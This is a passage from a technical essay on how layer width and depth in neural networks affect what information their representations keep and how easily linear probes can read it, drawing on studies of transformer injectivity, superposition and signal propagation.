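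The theorem is less restrictive than it may seem because there are finitely many prompts and infinitely many vectors. With finite precision, however, width matters. A vector of four 16-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible values, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ five-token prompts, so some must share a vector. At a width of 4,096, the same calculation guarantees that some prompts share a vector only when prompts are longer than about 4,200 tokens. By this count, a vector's maximum capacity grows in proportion to width, though the count includes every meaningless string of tokens.

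von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tested precision directly in Llama 3 and Qwen models. Rounding activations to 8 bits caused no collisions among the sampled prompts, while rounding them to 4 bits caused a few, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none when they rounded the weights to 4 bits, which leaves the activations themselves unrounded.

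The distance between prompts tends to grow with depth, mostly because the vectors representing them get longer. After correcting for vector length, von Strauss found roughly the same separation across layers and model sizes, with larger differences between the two model families. So there is no sign that larger models, which are usually wider, keep prompts further apart. The most similar pairs of prompts were harder to separate when the prompts were longer.

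Information that is present can also take a lot of computation to extract. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search to recover ten-token prompts from the last layer of GPT-2. They recovered 66.9 per cent of prompts exactly with up to 1,000 optimisation steps and 2,000 candidates per token, and 97.5 per cent with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. Most errors involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close to many others. Both tests used the same model and vectors, so the lower score was due to the weaker search rather than missing information.

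### What width makes easy to read

A linear probe and a unit in the next layer each take one weighted sum, without any search. If width limits what such a sum can recover, a narrow layer may keep all the information about its input yet leave much of it inaccessible to the rest of the network.

Superposition could have this effect, because features that share dimensions interfere with one another. Suppose that each feature has a direction *v*ᵢ of length 1 and that the layer's activation vector is the sum of its active features, *x* = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ. Reading feature *j* along its own direction gives

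*x* · *v*ⱼ = *a*ⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *a*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ)

The first term is the correct value and the second is interference from the other features. In a layer of width *d*, the overlap *v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ between two random directions averages zero and is typically about 1/√*d* in size. That is 0.044 at a width of 512 and 0.016 at 4,096.

These overlaps are small but add up. Suppose a layer represents 30,000 features in random directions, and 20 of them are active with a strength of 1. The interference on an inactive feature then has a standard deviation of about √(20/*d*), which is 0.20 at a width of 512 and 0.07 at 4,096. If we count a feature as active whenever its probe reading exceeds 0.5, we will wrongly count about 170 features at the smaller width and almost certainly none at the larger. A slower decoder that searches for the smallest set of features that adds up to the whole vector would usually find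 the correct 20 even at a width of 512. Trained networks can also have less interference than random directions produce, for instance by keeping features that often occur together further apart.

Liu, Liu and Gore connect this interference to model performance in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025). In their toy model, when all features share the space and overlap, the loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/*d* because the squared overlap between directions does. This holds for a wide range of feature frequencies. If the model instead represents only the most common features, extra width lets it represent rarer ones, and the improvement depends on how common those are. They found that features also overlap in this way in four families of open language models, whose loss falls roughly as the toy model predicts. This is good evidence that interference matters in real models,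 but loss is an indirect measure of it, and depth usually increases along with width in such families.

Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) give more direct evidence in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*. They trained two convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits, with 20 and 2,048 units in the layer before the output. Both reached 99.0 per cent accuracy. To see what that layer responded to, they grouped similar activation vectors and generated images that would produce each group's average. The wide network made distinctions that the task did not require. Unlike the narrow one, it had separate groups for 4s with a closed top, 2s with a loop and 7s with a crossing line. In networks trained on photographs, with accuracies of 82 and 83 per cent, the wide one also made unneeded distinctions, separating cars by colour and horses by the direction they faced.

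Gilboa and Gur-Ari then tested whether a linear classifier could use the additional information. They trained networks on one task, then retrained only the output layer on another. In one experiment, the networks first learned to tell how far an image of a digit had been shifted sideways, and the new output layer was then trained to identify the digit. Accuracy on the first task hardly depended on width, but accuracy on the second rose steeply as networks got wider.

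However, this experiment kept the number of weights constant by making narrow networks deeper. The widest had one hidden layer of 2,000 units and the narrowest had 20 layers of 250, so either width or depth could explain the result. Accuracy also rose fastest up to a width of 784, the number of pixels, and at that width it only matched a linear classifier trained on the pixels. Below that width, accuracy may be lower partly because the network cannot carry the whole image forward. The slower improvement above it is better evidence that wide layers make information easier to read.

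A second experiment avoids confounding width with depth. Gilboa and Gur-Ari trained convolutional networks to sort CIFAR-100 photographs into three broad classes and varied the width of the layer before the output. They then retrained the output layer to distinguish the 15 narrower classes within them, such as beavers and dolphins among aquatic mammals. Accuracy on the broad classes again hardly changed, while accuracy on the narrow ones rose with width. Part of this gain might come from giving the classifier more inputs, since even random features become more useful to a linear classifier as their number grows. Repeating the test on untrained networks of the same widths would show how large that part is.

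The same paper shows that comparing single neurons across widths can be misleading. In the wide networks, images generated to activate one neuron looked less like natural images than in the narrow ones, but images generated for whole activation vectors were easy to recognise. A researcher who looked only at single neurons would have concluded that widening the network destroyed information, when that information had become easier to read from the whole layer.

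### Depth loses information too

In a deep network with random weights, inputs become harder to tell apart with each layer, however wide the layers are. *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (Lou, Mingard and colleagues, 2022) describes this loss for fully connected ReLU networks, building on earlier work by Hayou and colleagues. In the limit of infinite width, the similarity between any two inputs' activations approaches the same constant, and its distance from that constant shrinks in proportion to 1/*l*² at layer *l*.

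The standard formula for such networks shows how quickly this happens. Two perpendicular inputs have a cosine similarity of 0, and their activations have a similarity of 0.32 after one layer, 0.74 after five and 0.87 after ten. The activations never become identical, so mutual information is not lost, as Lou and colleagues note. They call the loss one of geometric information. But a probe has to rely on ever smaller differences, much as it does when interference from other features grows.

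Information is also lost in the other direction, as the training signal travels back from the output. Lou and colleagues propose that training changes a network most usefully where the two losses balance, and they calculate that this point's distance from the input grows in proportion to *L*^(3/5) in a network with *L* layers. Doubling the depth should therefore move the point about 1.5 times as many layers from the input, so neither its layer number nor its relative depth stays constant. In fully connected networks of width 256 trained on three image datasets, the position of the layer whose potential weight changes best matched the labels followed this rule closely. The theory does not cover networks with residual connections, which can slow the loss.

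Training can prevent this kind of loss, but it can also add to it, as it does in the tunnel layers that Masarczyk and colleagues found in image classifiers. A layer cannot discard a detail and also keep it easy to read from its output, so some of the information that disappears with depth is lost because of abstraction, and the roles of depth and width cannot be fully separated.
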